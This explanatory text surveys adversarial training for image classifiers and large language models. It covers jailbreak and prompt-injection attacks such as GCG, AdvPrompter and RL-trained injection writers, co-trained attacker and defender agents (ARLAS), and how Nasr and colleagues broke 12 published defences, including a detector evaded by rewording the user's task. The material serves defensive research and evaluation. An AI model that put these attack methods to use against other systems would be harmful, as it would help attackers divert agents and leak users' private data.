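Poursaeed and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, varied the content of the image instead of adding noise within a budget. They used StyleGAN, a network that produces artificial photographs, and adjusted its internal settings, which control everything from broad features to colour, until the classifier made a mistake. On CIFAR-10, training on these images raised accuracy under this attack from 0.0% to 76.4% and clean accuracy from 96.1% to 96.5%. Training and testing used the same kind of attack, and the comparison includes no PGD-trained network, so it doesn't show that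 the robustness extends to other kinds of attack.

Poursaeed and colleagues applied the same attack to a classifier with a mathematical proof of robustness to small ℓ2 perturbations. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 21.7% on images with altered style. The proof covers only changes within its ℓ2 limit, so this result doesn't contradict it.

Varied perturbations have therefore not been shown to protect against attack families not used in training. The best evidence in their favour is the SVHN rotation result, which has no control for the generator and no counterpart on CIFAR-10. Variety from other sources can help somewhat. In tests by Kang and colleagues, AugMix raised an ordinarily trained ResNet's average score on unfamiliar attacks from 13.2 to 23.2, but this was less than half the score of ℓ2 adversarial training, which used a single, hand-designed attack.

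## Learned attackers in the training of language models

For image classifiers, the alternative to a learned attacker is PGD, which needs about ten gradient steps per image. For large language models (LLMs), the alternative is a search that can take 20 minutes or more per prompt. Few developers could run that search on every training batch, so adversarial training of LLMs depends much more on faster substitutes.

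The attacks in this section are mostly jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction, hidden in something the model reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page, that diverts the model to the attacker's purpose. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which, unlike robust accuracy, is better for the defender when it is lower.

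### Why text is slow to search

An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The gradient gives a direction to move those numbers. But an attacker who controls only the text has to swap one token for another, and usually no other token's embedding lies exactly in that direction.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known search method from 2023, uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps, then tries them on the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that one attack usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 tokens. They also consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable, because a small change in wording can change the model's behaviour a lot.

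Researchers have tried to avoid this search by perturbing the model's internal numbers instead of its input text, by predicting gradients instead of computing them, and by training another LLM to write the attacks.

### Perturbing internal representations

If the attack may change embeddings directly, gradient steps work much as they do on pixels. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) used this in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. One part of their loss trains the model to resist perturbed embeddings, and another keeps it useful on ordinary requests. They describe these attacks as orders of magnitude more efficient than a search over text. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) perturbs the model's hidden layers instead.

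This approach still computes a fresh attack for every batch, so it has no generator that could fall behind the model. The risk is that the perturbed embeddings usually match no real text, so the model trains against a different family of attacks from the one a real attacker uses. Image classifiers often did badly in that situation. The two families do overlap, though, because swapping a token also changes its embedding. A model that resisted every embedding change within a large enough budget would therefore resist token swaps too.

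Xhonneux and colleagues report that the robustness can carry over to text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified, linear version of the network design behind LLMs. In that model, the upper bound on error under text attacks falls as training allows larger perturbations to the embeddings. Real LLMs aren't linear, so the theory makes it plausible that the robustness carries over, but doesn't guarantee it.

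The 2024 study of hidden-layer perturbations evaluated its defence with six attacks, ranging from plain harmful requests to GCG suffixes and prompts rewritten by another LLM. These attacks do test whether robustness to hidden-layer perturbations carries over to text attacks, and GCG optimises its suffix against the model under test. But all six attacks already existed, so none was designed to exploit a weakness specific to the defence.

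Later work has brought some text attacks back into training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 method called MixAT added some text attacks to embedding perturbations and improved on embedding perturbations alone, with a comparable running time. The same survey describes a 2025 result that training on short adversarial suffixes can protect against quadratically longer ones. Short suffixes take less time to find, so this could make text attacks more practical in training.

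### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, keep the gradient step but skip the backward pass that normally computes the gradient. They estimate it from a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that one of the model's intermediate layers produces on the forward pass:

$$\nabla_x S(x,t)\;\approx\;A\,h(x)+b$$

Here x is the prompt's embeddings, S measures how strongly the model favours an output t that the attacker wants, and h(x) is the hidden state. The predictor consists only of the matrix A and the vector b. Ciosek and colleagues fit them by computing exact gradients for a small set of prompts and running a linear regression. An attack then needs only part of a forward pass, one matrix multiplication and an FGSM step.

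Their theory explains when a linear map is the right choice. Suppose that the hidden state H and the gradient G jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ and covariances Σ that are the same for every input. The average gradient for a given hidden state is then exactly linear in it, with

$$A=\Sigma_{GH}\,\Sigma_{HH}^{-1},\qquad b=\mu_G-A\,\mu_H$$

For example, if a single hidden value has a variance of 4 and its covariance with the gradient is 2, then A is 0.5.

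Ciosek and colleagues derive these conditions for an idealised network with infinitely wide layers and an embedding built from sines and cosines. Even for this network, the formula gives only the average gradient for a hidden state, which equals the true gradient only if the hidden state determines it completely. The theory also averages over networks with different random starting weights, whereas in practice the predictor is fitted to many prompts on one trained network. In that case, the formula still gives the linear map with the smallest average squared error, whatever the distribution, but that error may be large.

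In one experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from 2024, the predicted gradient had the correct sign for 61% of its entries, compared with 50% for guessing. Under a linear approximation, an FGSM step with these signs would gain 61 − 39 = 22% of what a step with the exact signs would gain, if the mistakes fell equally on large and small entries.

#### Faster but weaker attacks

The main experiments perturb embeddings and use prompts that the model refuses without a perturbation. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The one-step attack is FGSM, and the other rows use PGD.

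| Steps | HarmBench success, exact | HarmBench success, predicted | Successes per second, exact | Successes per second, predicted | JailbreakBench success, exact | JailbreakBench success, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 4.11 | 6% | 0% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 6.5% | 0.42 | 2.00 | 4% | 0% |
| 5 | 32.4% | 6.5% | 0.33 | 0.81 | 6% | 0% |
| 10 | 35.6% | 3.9% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 30% | 0% |

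With one step, prediction made the attack 12 times as fast and roughly halved its success rate, so it produced about six times as many successful attacks per second. Extra steps made the exact attack almost three times as successful but did not improve the predicted one. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that errors build up from step to step. On Qwen2.5-3B, however, using ten predicted steps instead of one raised the success rate from 11.6% to 18.7%, while ten exact steps reached 72.1%.

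The JailbreakBench test had only 50 prompts per model, so the true attack success rate could be several per cent even when the measured rate is zero. Every predicted attack on Llama-2-7B also scored zero on this test, while an attack using ten exact steps reached 26%.

Successes per second is a sensible measure for someone who needs many adversarial examples from any prompts. Adversarial training needs a different measure, because the inner maximisation should find a harmful perturbation for each training input. At the HarmBench rates, 1,000 prompts would yield about 68 successes with one predicted step and 356 with ten exact steps. Rerunning the fast attack on the same prompts wouldn't close the gap, since it would produce the same perturbations.

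A more accurate gradient didn't always make a better attack. Ciosek and colleagues attacked HarmBench prompts with a single step of fixed ℓ2 length, using gradient predictors fitted to either HarmBench or JailbreakBench. The HarmBench predictor matched the true gradient more closely, but its attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the JailbreakBench predictor. Attacks with the exact gradient succeeded 6.1% of the time. This probably reflects the weakness of a single long step more than the strength of prediction.

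#### Letting the real model choose

Predicting gradients worked better for GCG's search over text, where the predictions only shortlist token swaps and the model's true loss still determines which swap to keep. On HarmBench, success rates with exact and predicted gradients were about the same, at 5.0% and 4.4% on Qwen3-4B, 49.4% and 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B, and 17.2% and 19.4% on Llama-2-7B. Wherever the attacks worked at all, predicted gradients gave 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second as exact gradients.

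FGSM-SDI similarly combines a learned starting point with a real gradient for the final step. It is unclear how much the learned part contributes to the language-model attack. Random suffixes with no search did much worse, but Ciosek and colleagues didn't test a version that shortlists swaps at random and then picks the best by true loss, which might have done nearly as well.

#### What it would take to use this in training

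Ciosek and colleagues name adversarial training as a use for fast attacks, but they didn't train a model this way. Two calculations suggest the savings would be modest.

FGSM training uses one forward and backward pass to compute the attack and another to update the weights. Making the attack 12 times as fast shortens only the first, so if both take equally long, a batch takes 54% of its former time. Training would be less than twice as fast, even before counting the time needed to fit the predictor.

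Ciosek and colleagues measured fitting time only for Qwen2.5-3B with a single ℓ2 step, where it was 159 to 260 seconds. The predictor made up for that time after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked examples. Most of the fitting time was probably spent computing exact gradients. Fitting used 21 gradients for each of 50 or 80 prompts, or 1,050 or 1,680 in total, so the predictor breaks even soon after saving that many gradients.

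For a frozen model, a predictor fitted once can be used for millions of attacks. In adversarial training the weights change with every batch, and Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may require a new fit. With 32 examples per batch, the predictor would have to remain usable for 40 to 66 weight updates to save as much compute as the fit used. It receives current hidden states, which should help, but A and b would lag behind the model much as a generator lags behind its classifier. The experiments tested whether a predictor transfers between collections of prompts but not between versions of a model, so nobody knows how many updates it would remain usable for.

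Refitting the predictor throughout training might avoid the problem. Each weight update already requires a backward pass, which could also supply fresh gradients with little extra computation, as in "free" adversarial training on images. But the training loss usually rewards refusal, while the predictor must be fitted to gradients of the attacker's objective, so the two objectives would have to be compatible.

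### A model that writes attacks

AdvPrompter (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) is the closest counterpart to an image generator. It is an LLM that reads a harmful request and writes a suffix meant to make another LLM comply. Its creators, who include Amos, present it as an example of amortised optimisation.

Training alternates between search and imitation. A search builds suffixes from tokens to which AdvPrompter assigns high probability and keeps those that make the target most likely to comply. AdvPrompter then learns to produce these suffixes, which improves the proposals for the next search. The search uses the target's output probabilities but not its gradients.

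The trained attacker writes a suffix in one or two seconds, compared with 20 minutes or more for earlier methods. Training it took about 16 hours for a target with 7 billion parameters. A 20-minute search on similar hardware could have produced about 50 attacks in that time, so training the attacker saves time after about 50 attacks if the target stays the same.

Paulus and colleagues then used AdvPrompter for defence. They generated 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, paired the attacks with refusals, and fine-tuned the models on these pairs. The table gives attack success on validation requests.

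| Model | Fine-tuning | One attempt | Six attempts | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Before | 43.3% | 81.8% | 47.1 |
| | After | 0.9% | 3.8% | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Before | 58.7% | 93.3% | 59.4 |
| | After | 0.0% | 1.9% | 59.1 |

These figures measure resistance to AdvPrompter as it was before the models were fine-tuned. When Paulus and colleagues trained it further against the fine-tuned models, it was about a third as successful as it had been against the originals. A third of the original one-attempt success rates would be roughly 14% for Vicuna and 20% for Mistral, far above the 0.9% and 0.0% in the table. The models had therefore gained some robustness, but much of the apparent gain came from testing with an attacker that hadn't adapted.

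Even the retrained attacker had the same design as the original, and Paulus and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned models against GCG or human attackers. The scoring may also have favoured the defence. By default, they counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as an apology, although they found answers that apologised and then gave the harmful information. Fine-tuning on stock refusals makes such phrases more common.

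They stopped after one round and suggested alternating between the two models. They had also tried reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, but in 2024 it didn't give them an effective attacker. By 2025 other groups had trained effective attackers with RL, and several trained the attacker and the defender together.

### Training attacker and defender together

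*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARLAS, a method that trains one LLM, the attacker, to hide instructions in web pages and another, the agent, to do tasks on those pages. The agent holds invented private details such as passwords. If it leaks any, the attacker gains a point and the agent loses one. If it completes the task, the agent gains a point and the attacker loses one. If it fails without leaking anything, both lose a point, so the attacker isn't rewarded for merely stopping the agent from completing the task.

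The attacker and the agent first imitate successful examples from larger models, because without this training they succeed too rarely to learn from rewards. Reinforcement learning then proceeds in rounds. The attacker always faces the latest agent, but the agent faces attackers drawn at random from all earlier rounds. The random draw is meant to prevent cycles in which the agent forgets how to stop old attacks.

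Wang and colleagues tested every stage of the attacker against every stage of the agent, on tasks not used in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent, based on the open model Gemma 3 12B, leaked private details.

| Attacker | Original agent | Agent after imitation | Agent, round 5 | Agent, round 10 | Agent, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 16 | 22 | 16 | 13 | 11 |
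| Round 5 | 29 | 30 | 24 | 19 | 19 |
| Round 10 | 44 | 45 | 41 | 31 | 25 |
| Round 15 | 55 | 53 | 45 | 42 | 37 |

Each row shows progress against a fixed attacker. The last attacker succeeded against the original agent 55% of the time and against the final agent 37% of the time. Without an attack, the final agent completed 56% of tasks, compared with 38% for the original, so it didn't become safer by doing less.

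The results are less favourable when each agent is paired with the attacker from its own stage. The rate rises from 22% after imitation to 24%, 31% and 37%. The attacker improved faster than the agent, and 15 rounds were too few to show where either would stop improving.

Training against earlier attackers as well as the latest one seemed to help. In a separate comparison, the final ARLAS attacker succeeded 34% of the time against the agent trained with the full method, which includes earlier attackers, and 41% against an agent trained only with the latest attacker. It succeeded 39% of the time against an agent trained on attacks from an evolutionary search. The comparison may understate the benefit, because the attacker had trained against the full method's agent but not against the other two.

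Wang and colleagues also report that attacks succeeded less often against their trained model than against the original on AgentDojo, a benchmark with other tasks and attacks. This is evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attacks, but later tests of other defences showed that such evidence is weaker than it looks if the benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model as both attacker and defender, with a separate reward model to judge the answers. They prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every adversarial prompt safely. Like the theory for image classifiers, the proof is limited because it assumes that the attacker has no better attack left to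 find. The attacker in ARLAS improved steadily, which suggests that a practical run can end far from equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues tested five models on 14 benchmarks and report safety improvements of up to 95%. That figure is the best case, and benchmarks don't normally include an attacker trained against the finished model.

### Stronger attacks on trained defences

In an October 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated 12 published LLM defences, as earlier studies had done for image classifiers. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each one with whichever method seemed most promising: gradient search, an LLM trained with RL to write attacks, an evolutionary search guided by an LLM, or a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

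Three of the 12 defences train the model itself on attacks. The RL attacker broke Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, on 100% of HarmBench requests. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, failed in every case tested. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time.

These three all trained on attacks from hand-written rules and optimisation procedures, not against an attacker that kept learning. Nasr and colleagues compare them to image classifiers trained on weak or precomputed perturbations. In their view, only training that optimises attacks as it runs has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it optimises. The results are strong evidence against training on a fixed stock of attacks, but they don't settle whether a method such as ARLAS would withstand strong attacks.

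Data Sentinel, a detector of injected instructions, comes closer to that question. Its creators fine-tuned it with a min-max objective like that of adversarial training and reported that it missed almost no attacks. The RL attacker still evaded it every time and made the protected model carry out the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The attacks redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The min-max training had apparently not prepared the detector for this approach, which is what a representation gap would look like in text.

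Automated attackers also miss some attacks that work. On a subset of the defences, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Hundreds of people trying different ideas put in much more effort than one search, but the result means that a model can resist a strong automated attacker and still be easy for people to attack.

Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing time, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing time that would take. They also advise against using their attacks as a target for new defences. A defence trained against their RL attacker would need to be tested with a different attack.

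*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) has a useful design for such tests. It trains a new RL attacker from scratch against each combination of model and defence. The attacker trains on 15 harmful behaviours and then tries to elicit 85 others. Success on the 15 shows that the attacker has learned to beat the defence, and success on the 85 shows that the weakness is general. If the attacker fails on both, the reason may be that it was badly trained.

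The same study shows why the extra work is necessary. Under fixed attack templates, its defence lowered the attack success rate on the open model Qwen3-8B from 62.6% to 0.0%, with a margin of error up to 3.8%. MetaSecAlign had looked almost as good, at 2%, before it was tested with an adaptive attack.

### The case for repeated retraining

Developers of commercial models largely accept that training won't stop every attack. They argue that repeatedly finding new attacks and retraining still makes attacks rarer and harder to carry out.

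OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained an LLM with RL to write prompt injections. Before settling on an attack, this LLM can try it in a simulator, read how the agent reasoned and acted, then revise it and try again. It found attacks that led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it used some strategies that OpenAI's human testers hadn't found.

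OpenAI then trained the agent against the best attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said automated testing, RL and rapid response were the way to stay ahead of attackers.

OpenAI's plan relies on its attacker finding weaknesses before outsiders do. This is plausible, because the attacker can read the agent's private reasoning and use far more computing power than most criminals. But the post gives no attack success rates before or after retraining, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement would remain against an attacker that wasn't used in training.

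Anthropic also uses RL. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* says the training rewards Claude for recognising and refusing prompt injections in simulated web content. Anthropic reported that its own adaptive attacker, given 100 attempts in each environment, had a success rate of about 1% against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser. It called the remaining risk meaningful and didn't claim to have solved the problem.

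Anthropic's description suggests that the 1% is the success rate of individual attacks, so the risk depends heavily on the number of attempts. If every attack had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Successes probably cluster in the most vulnerable environments, which would make the real figure lower, but it could still be well above 1%.

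The Decoder reports that in a prompt-injection benchmark from the outside security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against the newer Opus 5, from July 2026. This fits the claim that repeated work on the problem helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the two models also differ in other ways.

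These low rates don't contradict the findings of Nasr and colleagues, who asked whether a determined attacker could eventually succeed. A developer with millions of users benefits if an attack takes a hundred attempts instead of one, particularly if the failed attempts are noticeable. Training may not be the only reason for the low rates, though. According to The Decoder, the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 5 fell to zero only with an additional mode that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions.
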